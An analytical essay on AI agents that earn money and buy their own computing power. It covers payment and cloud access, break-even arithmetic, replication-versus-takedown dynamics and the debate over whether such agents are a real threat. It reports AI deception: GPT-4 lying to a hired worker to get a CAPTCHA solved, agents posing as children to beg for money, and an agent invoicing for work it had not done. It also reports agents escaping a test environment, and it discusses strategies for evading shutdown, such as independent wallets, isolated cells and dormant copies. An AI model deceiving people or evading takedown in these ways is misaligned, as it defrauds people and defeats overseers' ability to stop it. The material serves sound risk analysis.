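# AI agents that earn money online and buy their own computing power: the risk and how it could be limited

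## What a self-funding AI agent is and how it would work

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a goal over many steps, using tools such as a browser, a command line or a payment account. A self-funding agent earns enough to cover its own running costs and spends that income itself. Somebody normally pays an agent's bills, and the agent stops when that person stops paying. A self-funding agent would not depend on a sponsor. AI safety researchers have taken an interest in this prospect, and cryptocurrency developers have been interested for rather longer.

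A self-funding agent could run an ordinary online business, such as selling poster designs. It writes a small website, registers a domain name and puts the site on a rented server. When a customer buys a poster, the money goes into an account or digital wallet that the agent can operate. The agent uses this money to pay for hosting and for inference (running a trained model to produce output), which is usually the largest cost. It can spend what remains on advertising, a second site, or another rented server where it starts a copy of itself. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) sketches this loop with the same example, in a diagram with illustrative figures of $5 coming in and $0.75 going out.

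### The access an agent needs

Running this loop requires web publishing, payment and cloud provisioning. Cloud provisioning means renting and setting up servers through a provider's website or its application programming interface (API), which lets one program send instructions to another. All three used to be designed for a person who fills in a sign-up form and types a card number.

That assumption is weakening. According to Cloudflare (2026), a company that hosts websites and carries their traffic, an agent needs an account, a way to pay and an API token (a secret code that identifies the account making a request) before it can put software online. Since April 2026 an agent can obtain all of these through a scheme that Cloudflare runs with the payments company Stripe. The agent opens the account, buys the domain and deploys the site. A person still has to log in to Stripe, accept Cloudflare's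 terms and supply a payment method, so there is still a human customer behind the account.

A bank ties an account to a verified person, but an agent could use a cryptocurrency wallet without one. The wallet is a set of cryptographic keys, and any person or software that holds the keys can spend the money. Qu and colleagues consider such wallets a necessary component for this reason. The agent could avoid bitcoin's price swings by using a stablecoin, a token meant to hold the value of a currency such as the dollar.

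*x402*, by Reppel, Caspers and colleagues (2025) at the cryptocurrency company Coinbase, proposes a protocol for spending this kind of money during an ordinary web request. The blockchain network Base sets out the steps in its guide *pay for services with x402*. The agent requests something from a server. The server answers with the status code 402, "Payment Required", and states the price, the token and the network. The agent's wallet signs a payment, and the agent sends the request again with the payment attached. The agent needs no subscription or API key. The protocol handles only the payment, so a cloud company that follows know-your-customer (KYC) rules, which require a business to verify its customers' identities before serving them, can still turn the agent away.

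The agent also needs a model to run on. It can buy inference from a company that hosts one, but the company can cut it off. Or it can use an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, and run it on rented machines with suitable chips. Nobody can withdraw a model the agent already has on disk, but the agent then has to find and pay for much more hardware.

### Self-sovereign agents

Qu and colleagues, who work at the National University of Singapore and the University of California, Berkeley, coined their term for something more demanding than an agent that pays its way. A self-sovereign agent, in their definition, is a persistent AI system that keeps itself running by acquiring and allocating resources. It plans, decides and acts through digital interfaces "without requiring ongoing human participation in its operational lifecycle". Such an agent has four properties:

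- Operational independence: it carries out tasks without a human overseeing it in real time.
- Resource autonomy: it obtains, manages and spends enough money or computing credit to keep going without a fixed sponsor.
- Persistence: it can move, copy or restart itself on different infrastructure, so that no single party can easily shut it down.
- Adaptive capability: it changes its behaviour, strategies or tools when conditions change.

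The paper then arranges the route from today's software to full self-sovereignty in four levels, each of which adds to the one before.

| Level | What the agent can do | How someone could stop it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Tool-assisted | Carries out long tasks with tools, on accounts and computing that a sponsor supplies | End the process or revoke its credentials |
| 2. Economically self-sustained | Controls funds, buys services, and expects to earn at least what it costs | Shut down its server or hosting account, whatever its balance |
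| 3. Replication-persistent | Rents new servers, transfers its keys and memory to them, and resumes work | Remove copies faster than new ones start |
| 4. Fully self-sovereign | Tests and installs changes to its own strategies, tools and code | No single administrator can |

A self-funding agent has reached level 2, which the table shows gives it little protection. Even with a large balance, it may vanish when one hosting company closes one account. Level 3 removes this weakness if λ_spawn > λ_takedown, where λ_spawn is the rate at which working copies come online and λ_takedown is the rate at which other parties remove them. This inequality is a simplification, because copies that all buy inference from the same company or draw on the same wallet can disappear together in an afternoon, which could not be predicted from an average takedown rate.

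An agent also does not have to reach the levels in order. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) describes agents that break into machines and install copies of themselves there, which requires hacking skill but no income. Replication and self-funding are separate abilities, so evidence that an agent can do one is only weak evidence that it can do the other.

"Self-sovereign" refers to who pays for the agent and who can stop it. Qu and colleagues analyze only agents that pursue a high-level objective set by a developer, such as earning steady revenue. These agents can adapt how they pursue the objective, but they do not choose their own purposes. The analysis does not assume that they are conscious.

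### The break-even condition

Qu and colleagues state the threshold for level 2 as a formula:

E[R] ≥ C_inf + C_tool + C_cloud + C_tx + C_retry

R is the agent's total revenue over a given period, such as a day, and E[R] is its expected value, the average of the possible outcomes weighted by their probability. The right-hand side adds up the costs for the same period. C_inf is the cost of inference, whether the agent pays per model call or rents chips. C_tool covers external tools and paid APIs, C_cloud covers servers and storage, and C_tx covers fees on cryptocurrency transactions. C_retry is the cost of failures, such as repeated calls and discarded work. The categories overlap a little because the paper lists language-model APIs under tools and model calls under inference, so anyone filling in real numbers has to count each bill only once.

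The last term, C_retry, matters because failed attempts can multiply the cost of a job. If each attempt costs c and succeeds with probability p, an agent that keeps trying until it succeeds spends an average of c/p per finished job. An agent that succeeds one time in four therefore has to charge at least four times the cost of an attempt to break even. Cheaper inference lowers c and better reliability raises p, so either could let an agent cover its costs, but only if it has customers. Whether published web content attracts enough of them has to be found by testing, not from the formula.

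The condition also concerns averages, so an agent can meet it and still run out of money if the server bill falls due before the customer pays. Qu and colleagues therefore have the agent keep reserves. Somebody must also supply the start-up money, since the formula covers only running costs. Leaving out free help, such as promotional cloud credits or an hour a person spent opening accounts, can easily make the result look better than it is. An agent that exactly breaks even survives without growing. To start a copy, it needs a surplus, and the copy must then earn its own revenue.

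These costs set language-model agents apart from older self-copying software such as computer worms, which spread at almost no expense. A frontier model needs a lot of computing power for as long as it runs, and *on the loose*, an essay on self-sovereign agents, treats this need as the only intrinsic limit on how far such agents could multiply.

### Who owns the agent and who can stop it

Discussions of agents with money often confuse three different arrangements. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) helps separate them by distinguishing an agent's mandate, which is its authority to act for somebody, from its ownership, which is a practical matter of who keeps it running and can shut it down. For example, a customer may hold the mandate while a software vendor can shut the agent down.

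Most commonly, an agent spends its owner's budget. In Cloudflare's scheme, for example, Stripe gives the provider a payment token, so the agent never sees the card number, and by default the agent can spend at most $100 a month with any one provider. Such an agent can buy domains and servers, but it isn't self-funding, because the money is its owner's and the owner can turn the agent off.

An agent that has an owner can also fund itself. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (Hu and Fangting, 2026) describes how this works on a blockchain. The owner sets the objective, holds the controlling keys and collects the profit. The agent receives income in its own wallet and spends it on inference, computing and storage. The paper calls this balance of income and spending a "digital metabolism". Its example of an existing system is Spore.fun, a project launched in 2024 whose agents hold wallets, issue crypto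 tokens to fund themselves and create successor agents.

How much control the owner keeps depends largely on how the wallet is set up. Qu and colleagues compare three designs for an agent that makes copies of itself. If all copies share one wallet with the developer, the developer can cut off their computing power by withdrawing the funds. If each copy has a private wallet and sends the developer part of any money above a set balance, the developer earns an income but can no longer cut off the copies' funds. If every wallet is fully independent, the developer has neither control nor profit. Qu and colleagues expect the designs that pay the developer to appear first. If so, most early self-funding agents would have an owner who wants them to keep running.

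The last kind of agent has no owner in charge. Someone may release it on purpose, it may escape from its developer, or its owner may neglect it. Hu and Fangting imagine an owner who dies or loses the keys while the agent keeps trading. Nothing in the wallet records the change, and the heirs may have a legal claim to an agent they cannot access. Hu and Fangting call such agents "feral". Their paper is speculative design built around a fictional technical standard dated 2035, so it describes one way this could happen but does not estimate how often it would.

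Rough evidence suggests that organisations already lose track of agents. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) cites a survey, commissioned by a vendor of control tools, in which 82 per cent of organisations had discovered unapproved agents in operation and only a fifth had a set procedure for shutting old ones down. These agents were presumably running at their organisations' expense, so they would stop if the organisations missed a payment, whereas an agent with its own income could keep running.

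An AI agent without an owner is not necessarily rogue. It might only do harmless work, such as selling translations. *on the loose* illustrates the difference with an incident in which OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and got into the networks of the AI company Hugging Face without any human's approval. Those agents were rogue but still had an owner, since their model never left OpenAI's computers and OpenAI paid for every step.

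### Where the worry came from

The idea is older than capable language models. In *StorJ*, the Bitcoin developer Gregory Maxwell (2011) described a file-storage service that would charge in bitcoin, rent servers with its revenue and start copies of itself on other hosts. He conceded that the program could not find new hosts by itself "due to a lack of sufficiently powerful AI", and proposed that it buy the instructions from people. According to Bitcoin Wiki's *Agent*, when a copy cannot break even, its balance runs out and the hosting company deletes it.

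AI safety researchers began to study the question seriously in 2023. Before OpenAI released GPT-4, it gave early versions to the Alignment Research Center (ARC), whose evaluation team, ARC Evals, later became the independent organisation METR. According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), ARC put the model in a simple program and investigated whether that program, running on a cloud server with a little money and an account for a language-model API, could make more money, set up copies of itself and become more robust. ARC found that it could not. In the best-known episode from these tests, GPT-4 told a hired worker that it had a vision impairment so that the worker would solve a CAPTCHA (a test meant to keep out bots). *AI Finds A Way* (2026) points out that a researcher relayed the messages, so the episode involved more human help than most retellings suggest.

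The ARC Evals paper *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, 2023) then named this danger autonomous replication and adaptation (ARA). It defined ARA as the ability to make money, use it to get more computing power, install and improve its own model and supporting software on new systems, and notice when a strategy fails and switch to another, all without human help. A model can have this capability while still running securely on a company's servers. The definition does not require that the model be able to steal its own parameters, so that the threshold would remain useful after a leak or theft.

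The researchers built four agents from GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude and gave them 12 tasks, all of which they judged easier than ARA. All four agents found a password in a file system. At least one agent completed each of three other tasks: making a phone call through an online service, looking up a figure on Wikipedia and listing the day's top BBC stories. No agent completed any of the remaining eight. One created a Bitcoin wallet but got stuck trying to find the wallet's credentials. The same agent needed web hosting for a simulated phishing attack and tried to sign up with a made-up email address. It gave up on one provider at a security check, then got stuck in a loop clicking the wrong button on the next provider's site.

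Later the same year, Hjalmar Wijk, who co-wrote the study, made a rough personal attempt to define the threshold. Wijk's agent starts in an unmonitored data centre with internet access, a copy of its own model and code, and a modest sum of money. It passes if it can earn more than it costs to run, use the money to set up working replicas and become plausibly hard to shut down. Almost any agent past the threshold should be able to open an email account and an Amazon cloud account. A harder, borderline task is to build a website with bookings and payments for a freelance client, based on an advertisement that offered about $2,000. The cloud-account task leaves out bot detection, which is one of the first obstacles a real agent would meet.

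The 2023 scores are now out of date. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) still reported 0% on ARA tasks across 100 trials. But in *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025), systems copied their full parameters to another machine and ran there, and by 2026 the agents in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* were breaking into the machines first. These later experiments test the copying half of ARA. Separate evidence covers what agents earn when someone gives them real money.

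## The case that such agents are close and dangerous

People who worry about self-funding agents usually start from the claim that building one requires no new inventions. Wallets, cloud deployment, paid online work and automated updating already exist, and Qu and colleagues argue that a developer only has to combine them. They call self-sovereign agents "not a distant hypothetical but a near-term possibility that demands proactive analysis".

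### Combining parts that already exist

The combined system would run three loops at the same time. In the first, the agent earns money and spends it on inference and servers. Some services, such as OpenRouter, already accept cryptocurrency for model calls, so the money need not pass through a bank. In the second, the agent saves a set sum, rents another server and copies its code and settings to it. In the third, it tracks its profits, failures and account bans, proposes a change to its own strategy or code, tests the change in isolation and installs it. If results get worse, it restores the old version.

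The evidence is much better for some of these parts than for others. Copying is the easiest part. *Personality Self-Replicators*, a 2026 essay on agents that run on the open-source program OpenClaw, points out that only about 50 KB of text distinguishes one such agent from another. Anyone can download the rest of the software, and the model stays with the company that hosts it. An agent with the login for a cloud account can therefore create a server, install OpenClaw, copy its text files across and start a second agent. Uploading those files takes about a second, whereas an agent that had to copy a large model's parameters might need to upload a terabyte.

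Earning money is the weakest part of this case. Qu and colleagues cite an agent that published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week, according to a LinkedIn post by the man who built it. They also say that MiniMax M2.5, an inexpensive model, costs about a dollar an hour to run. At that price, $200 would just cover a week of nonstop operation, which costs about $168. But nothing indicates that the blog agent used this model, and the calculation leaves out the builder's time.

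Qu and colleagues also became more cautious as they revised the paper. In the March 2026 version, they wrote that benchmarks showed agents covering their operating costs on a range of tasks. The April version drops this claim and instead cites a success rate of 2.5 per cent on the Remote Labor Index, which tests agents on real freelance projects. The figure comes from a 2025 paper, so it may understate what newer agents can do. The index doesn't test whether an agent can find clients or make a profit.

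Having all the parts also does not guarantee a system that keeps running. The April version stresses that small errors build up over long tasks. For example, an agent with a 1 per cent chance of making a fatal mistake each day has only about a 37 per cent chance of lasting 100 days (0.99^100 ≈ 0.37). A fatal mistake could be as simple as following instructions on a malicious web page to send its money away.

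### How close the danger is

Warnings about timing became more urgent in the autumn of 2026. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet within six to 12 months (Ortutay, 2026, *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios*). Sceptics replied that the agents in recent incidents were pursuing goals that people had set. This does little to answer Qu and colleagues, because the agents they describe also pursue a developer's goal. A more important difference between the two scenarios is that Amodei was describing a botnet, a network of machines that someone controls through malware, whose agents steal their computing power and so need no income.

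*A language model on the computer that runs my lights* (Saxton, 2026) describes how Anthropic's researchers bought 15 Android TV boxes at about $55 each and ran a model with 26 billion parameters across them. The model produced 0.39 tokens (fragments of words) per second, so an answer of 1,000 tokens would take about 43 minutes. In a separate test on eight emulated Android devices, the model GLM-5.2 spread to all eight in four out of five trials. The researchers treated this result as an upper bound because they had left a debugging port open without a password, and they wrote that they "don't yet have a full rogue replicator".

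Sourbut (2026), in *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity*, takes a similar view of the year's incidents. AI agents have already broken into other people's systems and out of their own test environments, but a full escape is still hypothetical, though perhaps near. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey that discusses "Unstoppable Autonomous Agents" with wallets, reports that the length of task frontier agents can complete alone has doubled about every seven months since 2019. These findings make it look closer that agents could copy themselves and keep running for a long time, but they are much weaker evidence on whether an agent can earn enough to cover its costs.

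### Why a family of copies could persist

A self-funding agent can outlast its sponsor. In an extreme case described by Hu and Fangting, an agent on a blockchain that runs out of money merely freezes until somebody sends more to its wallet, perhaps decades later. Outsiders also cannot halt a cryptocurrency transaction unless they control most of the network's computers, according to *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts* (2025). This mostly protects the agent's money, although a company that issues a stablecoin can still freeze the tokens. The agent's model still has to run on somebody's hardware.

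A single agent on a single server therefore remains easy to stop. Qu and colleagues instead consider a family of copies, each of which can earn money and start more copies. The family persists if new copies start faster than other parties remove old ones (λ_spawn > λ_takedown).

Suppose 100 copies of an agent are running, and each week they start 20 new copies while hosting companies remove 15. After one week there are 105 copies, an increase of 5 per cent. If both rates stay in proportion to the number of copies, there are about 1,260 after a year (100 × 1.05^52). If hosting companies instead remove 25 of every 100 copies each week, the number falls by 5 per cent a week and about seven are left after a year.

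The inequality leaves out several practical factors, the most important of which is a takedown that hits many copies at once. If 90 of the 100 copies buy inference from one company, and the company blocks them all on the same day, the remaining ten would need about 47 weeks to get back to 100 at 5 per cent a week. Two such blocks a year would shrink the family even if it grew at that rate the rest of the time. If all 100 copies used that company, one block would stop them all.

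A company can block an agent that relies on its model. *Personality Self-Replicators* predicted that this would protect people at first, because only a few companies offered models good enough to run a long-lived agent, but that the protection would weaken as open-weight models became good enough too. An agent that switches to an open-weight model escapes the block, but it has to find a host for the model or pay for the hardware to run it.

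A small family can also die out by chance. In the standard model of births and deaths at constant rates, a line that starts from one copy with the growing family's rates has a 15/20, or 75 per cent, chance of eventually dying out. With ten copies, the chance that all their lines die out is only about 6 per cent (0.75^10). Catching such a family in its first weeks is therefore much more useful than catching it later.

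Starting copies also costs money. If each new copy needs $100 for a server and starting funds, 20 new copies a week cost $2,000, so each of the 100 existing copies has to earn $20 a week above its running costs. When the copies compete for the same customers, this surplus shrinks as the family grows, so the family can stop growing even if no one acts against it.

### The chain of harms

Qu and colleagues describe several harms, and Hjalmar Wijk's 2023 sketch of autonomous replication adds a larger one. Money from one can pay for the next, but they require quite different abilities, and an agent funded by its owner could cause most of them.

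| Harm | What the agent must be able to do | Does it require self-funding? |
|---|---|---|
| Spam or fraud | Contact strangers, take payments and shift towards whatever pays | No |
| Harm with no accountable owner | Keep running after its owner has gone | Yes, unless it steals its computing power |
| Competition with freelancers | Finish paid work reliably and cheaply | No |
| Hiring people for physical tasks | Pay them and write clear instructions | No |
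| A rich agent that improves itself | All of the above, and also replicate, resist shutdown and do AI research | Probably, or large-scale theft |

**Spam and fraud.** An agent that adjusts its strategy to its income may find that spam or scams pay better than lawful work, even if its developer never intended this. COAI Research's *When AI Earns Its Own Existence* examines Automaton, an open-source agent with the tagline "If it cannot pay, it stops existing". Automaton has three written laws, which forbid harm and require honest work but allow it to conceal its strategy from strangers. It cannot edit the laws, but it can rewrite much of the code around them. COAI Research argues that an agent short of money could interpret words such as "harm" to suit itself, but grants that current versions probably cannot do serious damage.

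Milder forms of this behaviour have already appeared. Tangermann (2026) reported in *AI Has Learned to Panhandle* that agents were asking strangers for $20 to avoid being shut down, and that some pretended to be children. In Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), one agent invoiced strangers for work it had not done.

Drift can also happen without any single agent changing its behaviour. Suppose that 99 copies sell translations and just break even, so their number stays the same, while one copy runs a scam and the number of scammers grows by 5 per cent a week. The scammers would outnumber the translators in less than two years. Hu and Fangting expect this kind of selection among agents without owners, where "whatever sustains the metabolism" survives.

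But fraud attracts complaints, so agents that run scams should be taken down more often than agents that translate. Qu and colleagues expect alignment training, which teaches a model to respect legal and ethical limits, to make drift less likely, but they don't think it can rule it out. One commenter on *Personality Self-Replicators* argued that most self-replicating agents might be welcome trading partners, because honest trade is a much larger part of the economy than crime.

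The law holds people responsible for what software does. Qu and colleagues cite a 2025 Florida case in which a judge allowed product liability claims to proceed against a chatbot's developers after a teenager's suicide. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) applies the same principle to agents that keep running after their task is done. It attributes their actions to the organisation that first deployed them, even though nobody there oversees them any longer.

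The problem is mainly practical. Copies that keep changing their own code drift from the original design, which makes it harder to trace a harm to a developer's decision. If the developer launched the agent anonymously, there may be nobody to sue. Even if a victim finds the developer, the developer may have no way to turn the agent off.

Qu and colleagues expect competition from self-funding agents to affect remote software work most, because clients can often split it into small pieces and check each one against objective criteria. Clients would get faster and cheaper work, and many entry-level and mid-level programmers would lose income. An agent can accept any price above its running costs, while a person also has to cover living expenses. But agents run by a company can undercut freelancers in the same way, so the concern applies to AI labour in general rather than to self-funding agents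 in particular.

COAI Research sees a longer-term danger in the same trend, drawing on the "gradual disempowerment" thesis of Kulveit and colleagues. The thesis is that states and companies serve people's interests largely because they depend on people's work, taxes and purchases. If agents mostly traded with each other, that dependence would weaken. Agents would need a large share of the economy for this to happen, and a blog that earns $200 a week is very far from that scale.

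A website called RentaHuman already lets agents hire people for physical tasks, so an agent can act offline without a robot. Qu and colleagues imagine an agent that recruits couriers to distribute drugs. Hu and Fangting discuss a legal problem from Krook's work on AI as a criminal mastermind. An agent could divide a crime into jobs that each look innocent, so no worker would know enough to be guilty, and the agent cannot have criminal intent in law. Hired workers could also pass identity checks on the agent's behalf.

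Wijk worried that an agent capturing even a fraction of the cybercrime or outsourcing industry could control billions of dollars. It might have none of a human criminal's moral limits, and it could work to improve its own abilities in dangerous fields such as the design of biological weapons. Wijk thought the risk from such a system would be very hard to bound.

People who take self-replicating agents seriously disagree about how likely they are to do serious harm. *Personality Self-Replicators* compares the expected damage to that of computer viruses, which cost a lot of money and erode trust but do not threaten civilisation. In March 2026 its author put the chance of serious harm from such agents that year below 20 per cent. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, argues that some replicating systems might spread widely without ever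 being able to do large-scale harm, but that one capable of causing a catastrophe might be extraordinarily difficult to shut down. On this view, the worst outcomes depend on what the model can do, and a steady income only makes a dangerous model harder to stop.

### Replies to the main objections

One objection Qu and colleagues answer is that developers have no motive to build an agent they cannot control. They reply that platforms often suspend accounts or change their rules, so an agent that depends on no single platform should earn more reliably. This is a good argument for spreading an agent over several hosts, but a much weaker one for giving up control of the wallet, since a developer can use several hosts and still keep the money.

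Their second, stronger reply to this objection is that some people will release independent agents as an experiment, whether or not it pays. Automaton shows that at least one developer finds the idea attractive. Their historical parallels are mixed, because Bitcoin's creator stayed anonymous but Tim Berners-Lee and Richard Stallman launched the World Wide Web and the GNU project under their own names.

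The April version adds the objection that earning a living is too hard for an agent. Qu and colleagues accept this as "valid near-term", but answer that an agent needs a profit only in some narrow line of work, or only from time to time, and that falling costs will make more kinds of work profitable. The first part seems right, because an agent that shuts down its server between jobs has few bills. Falling costs help less than they appear to, because they also make it cheaper for customers to run their own agents, which pushes down the price a self-funding agent can charge.

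Another objection is that cloud companies, platforms and governments can prevent such agents through central control. Qu and colleagues reply that agents can spread across providers and countries, so control "affects prevalence, not existence". They are probably right that no control will stop every agent, but they concede that controls can reduce the number of agents. That matters because fraud, wage competition and cleanup costs all grow with that number.

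The paper's own inequality makes the concession larger, because once takedowns outpace new copies, a family dies out and only new launches can replace it. In the example with 25 removals a week, the family shrinks by 5 per cent a week. If people also launched one new agent every week, the total would settle at around 20, because 5 per cent of 20 is one. A few investigators could deal with that many. The March version of the paper also lists identity checks, CAPTCHAs and bans on automated accounts as a significant barrier to long-term operation, which fits poorly with treating central control as a minor obstacle.

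Qu and colleagues reply that the threat of legal liability works only if a court can find the agent's owner, and a self-sovereign agent may keep running after its owner has left. They add that the law will not deter everyone who acts from ideology or malice. Their argument holds for anonymous launches but not for the agents they expect to appear first, which send money back to their developer. Those payments give the developer something to lose and may give investigators a trail to follow. Liability also works before launch, while a person is still deciding whether to go ahead.

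The last objection is that such agents will be too rare to matter. Qu and colleagues answer that early malware, botnets and blockchains also looked marginal at first. Malware can also be hard to eliminate. *Personality Self-Replicators* recounts that agencies from eight countries seized the servers of the malware Emotet and made arrests in 2021, but it was spreading again within a year. However, Emotet had human operators, and Qu and colleagues' examples leave out the fringe technologies that disappeared. Whether a few agents matter depends on what each can do. Twenty agents selling translations would hardly be noticeable, whereas a single agent of the kind Wijk described could be a disaster.

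## The case that such agents would fail, stay small or be contained

Sceptics about self-funding agents make three claims that people often confuse. Some think an agent cannot earn enough to cover its costs. Others accept that it can, but expect it to stay too small to matter. A third group accepts that such agents could grow, but expects people to find and stop them. These claims depend on different facts, so evidence for one may not support another.

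| Sceptical claim | What has to be true | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent cannot earn its keep | Income stays below running costs in every line of work open to it, and nobody covers the gap | One profitable niche, regular donations or stolen computing power |
| It survives but stays small | Its surplus runs out early, and a small population cannot do serious harm | A few agents with one dangerous skill |
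| It grows but people stop it | Growth makes it visible, somebody is willing to act, and finding one copy leads to most of the others | Copies that have nothing traceable in common |

The strongest part of the sceptical case combines the claims about size and detection. A small agent may go unnoticed, but it has little money or computing power to do harm with, and acquiring more would attract attention. This argument fails if an agent can do serious harm while still small enough to hide, or if many small groups of agents can together become large without the discovery of one leading investigators to the others.

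### Failing to survive

A commenter on *Personality Self-Replicators* who ran an OpenClaw agent for research tasks reported that it needed an expensive frontier model, Claude Opus 4.6, to be at all effective. The agent could work in the background but was passive, and it kept stopping to ask for permission, even for things its user wanted done. The commenter thought that an agent might pay for inference with the proceeds of cryptocurrency scams, but doubted that such scams would bring in enough money to support many agents.

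Both obstacles depend on the model. The same commenter expected them to weaken within six to nine months, when open-weight models caught up with Opus 4.6, because anyone can retrain an open-weight model to remove its caution. The best open-weight models have now passed that level. Passivity therefore protects much better against an agent that drifts out of control by accident than against one that someone built to survive.

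Another commenter found that almost every agent they tried got stuck on a common CAPTCHA, reCAPTCHA v2, unless it had outside help. They did not expect agents to overcome every such obstacle all at once, so defenders should have many failed attempts to study first. This is reasonable if someone notices the failures, but a hosting company may reject a sign-up without ever learning that an agent made it.

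An agent also does not have to break even from its first day. *Personality Self-Replicators* lists several free or low-cost ways to start, including the free tiers of Oracle Cloud and Render, a credit card number the owner has given the agent, and a browser still logged in to Google Pay. Its author still expects most agents to need money of their own eventually.

A third commenter worked out how an agent might use a small amount of start-up money. Suppose it has 1 ether, a unit of cryptocurrency, which the commenter took to be enough for about 500 million tokens of inference. Because agents often lose control of their money, it might do better to split this among 100 copies than to give it all to one. Each copy would have 0.01 ether, enough for about 5 million tokens. If each has a 3 per cent chance of becoming self-supporting before its money runs out, the chance that at least one succeeds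 is about 95 per cent (1 − 0.97^100).

That calculation assumes that the copies fail for unrelated reasons, as when one loses its wallet to a thief and another crashes. If all 100 are trying to sell something nobody wants, they will all fail, and starting more copies only divides the same loss among more of them. The claim that agents cannot cover their costs is therefore much stronger if the problem is a lack of customers than if it is unreliability.

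### A low bar and a large disadvantage

The fullest debate about how large such agents could grow took place in 2024 on the AI Alignment Forum, a site for technical discussion of AI safety. In *We might be dropping the ball on Autonomous Replication and Adaptation*, Segerie (2024) argued that people were paying too little attention to ARA and called for a nonproliferation treaty. The post's example is a model that earns enough to keep renting a chip at $1 an hour.

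Segerie expected the number of copies to level off, and thought the first such agents would probably be very dumb and easy to stop if they caused enough disruption. Segerie worried about later agents that could hide and adapt. Some copies could lie dormant on private computers while cloud companies cleaned up their servers, and a single surviving copy could start the spread again. Segerie put the chance of an irreversible process and a gradual loss of control at 60 per cent if agents reached this stage.

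Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, replied that ARA was "just not a very compelling threat model". He argued that independent agents would operate at the fringes of society and spend much of their effort avoiding people who wanted to shut them down. To stay relevant, they would also have to improve as fast as the leading AI companies' models, with far less computing power. Ngo accepted that superintelligent agents could manage all this, with terrible results. His argument applies to agents with roughly human or slightly superhuman abilities.

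Ngo also thought people had misunderstood the purpose of ARA, which researchers introduced mainly as a benchmark because it roughly tracks other dangers and is easier to measure. He reported that "Paul", presumably Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, regretted how much people had come to treat it as a threat in its own right.

This distinction matters because ARA is a low bar. If every AI system capable of causing a catastrophe could also rent and pay for a server, then a system that cannot do so is probably safe in that respect, but one that can is not necessarily dangerous. Ngo at first compared buying computing power to things most people could do, whereas the more plausible routes to catastrophe involve expert-level hacking or better. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied that ARA probably requires the skills of a decent software engineer. Ngo agreed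 but still saw a large gap between the two levels of skill.

Greenblatt agreed that ARA was not very worrying by itself, but thought it a useful threshold because a model below it poses little direct danger. A model above it would need only a moderate ability to improve itself, or to train a successor, for the situation to look "reasonably scary". Evaluators would also struggle to show that the model lacked this ability, since there are so many ways it could improve.

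A hypothetical example shows the size of the compute disadvantage. Suppose an AI company trains a model on 100,000 chips for three months. An agent renting 100 chips would need 250 years to do the same amount of computing, and at Segerie's price of $1 an hour per chip, it would spend about $876,000 a year. Even if better methods cut the computing needed for a given level of ability by two-thirds every year, more than six years would pass before 100 chips could train an equally capable model in three months, and by then the company would have moved on to newer models.

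A company also has staff, bulk discounts and legal access to customers. An agent that has just escaped with a copy of a frontier model would start with none of these, and it would face an enormous number of other copies working for people, some of them on computer security. Ngo considered these deliberately deployed models a greater concern, because some would be misaligned (pursuing goals their developers did not intend) and companies would be giving them sensitive work such as AI research. One commenter pointed out that this argument is about which danger arrives first, so it does not show that the independent agents are harmless.

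But an agent can get a better model without training one. It can download each new open-weight model as it comes out, or steal a company's progress, as another commenter on Segerie's post suggested. An agent that relies on downloads would trail the frontier by about as much as open-weight models do. It would be very unlikely to overtake the leading companies, but it would keep getting more capable without paying for research.

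Ngo's argument is strongest against takeover, because an agent trying to take over from governments and companies would have to beat opponents who have better models and more of them. The argument is weaker against harms that require only a fixed level of skill. A scam only has to fool its victim. Helping somebody design a biological weapon may also require only a certain level of skill, and an agent that reaches it is still dangerous even if a company has a better model.

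Stealing computing power could also reduce the disadvantage. One commenter imagined agents hacking into machines to gain more computing power than the AI companies had. When the debate resumed on the forum LessWrong in 2026, a sceptic answered that chips able to run frontier models are too valuable for their owners to neglect, and that a data centre's owner would notice the intrusion, switch the machines off and reset them. Someone who works in cybersecurity was less confident about other companies' defences, and estimated that at least two in three companies could not withstand a targeted attack of medium skill for more than a few weeks. Stolen home and office computers could run smaller, much less capable models.

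The same sceptic forecast that rogue agents would never control more than 1 per cent of the computing power used for AI inference. Even a share that small could support a large criminal operation. *Personality Self-Replicators* estimated that companies were already serving tens of trillions of tokens a day. One per cent of just 10 trillion is 100 billion, which would be enough for 1,000 agents using 100 million tokens a day each.

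### Growing without being found

Ngo argued that agents become easier to detect and shut down as they do more work. If they spent millions of dollars on computing, they would effectively be large criminal organisations, and the authorities would have many ways to find them. Hjalmar Wijk's 2023 sketch of autonomous replication described agents with billions of dollars. He agreed that people could limit the agents' scale, but thought that shutting down every one might be quite hard because they could work in dozens or hundreds of separate cells, each with its own security and methods. He compared them to insurgencies and hacker networks, which have often survived even when governments spent heavily to eliminate them.

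Suppose an agent has 100 copies, and investigators have a 2 per cent chance of finding any given copy in a month. The chance that they find at least one that month is about 87 per cent (1 − 0.98^100). If all the copies share a wallet or a control server, that one discovery may expose the whole network, a risk that separating the copies could reduce.

If the copies were instead divided into ten cells of ten, and finding one copy exposed only its own cell, each cell would have about an 18 per cent chance of exposure in a month (1 − 0.98^10). Investigators would remove just under two cells a month on average. The population could maintain itself if each surviving cell founded a new one roughly every five months. The same rate of discovery would probably destroy the linked network within a month or two.

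Real cells would be much less independent than this, because copies of one model tend to make the same choices. They may all pick the same lenient hosting company or leave the same pattern in its records. A commenter on *Personality Self-Replicators* similarly argued that agents might come to rely too heavily on one way of replicating, which would give defenders an easy target. Human hacker networks have an advantage here because their members are different people.

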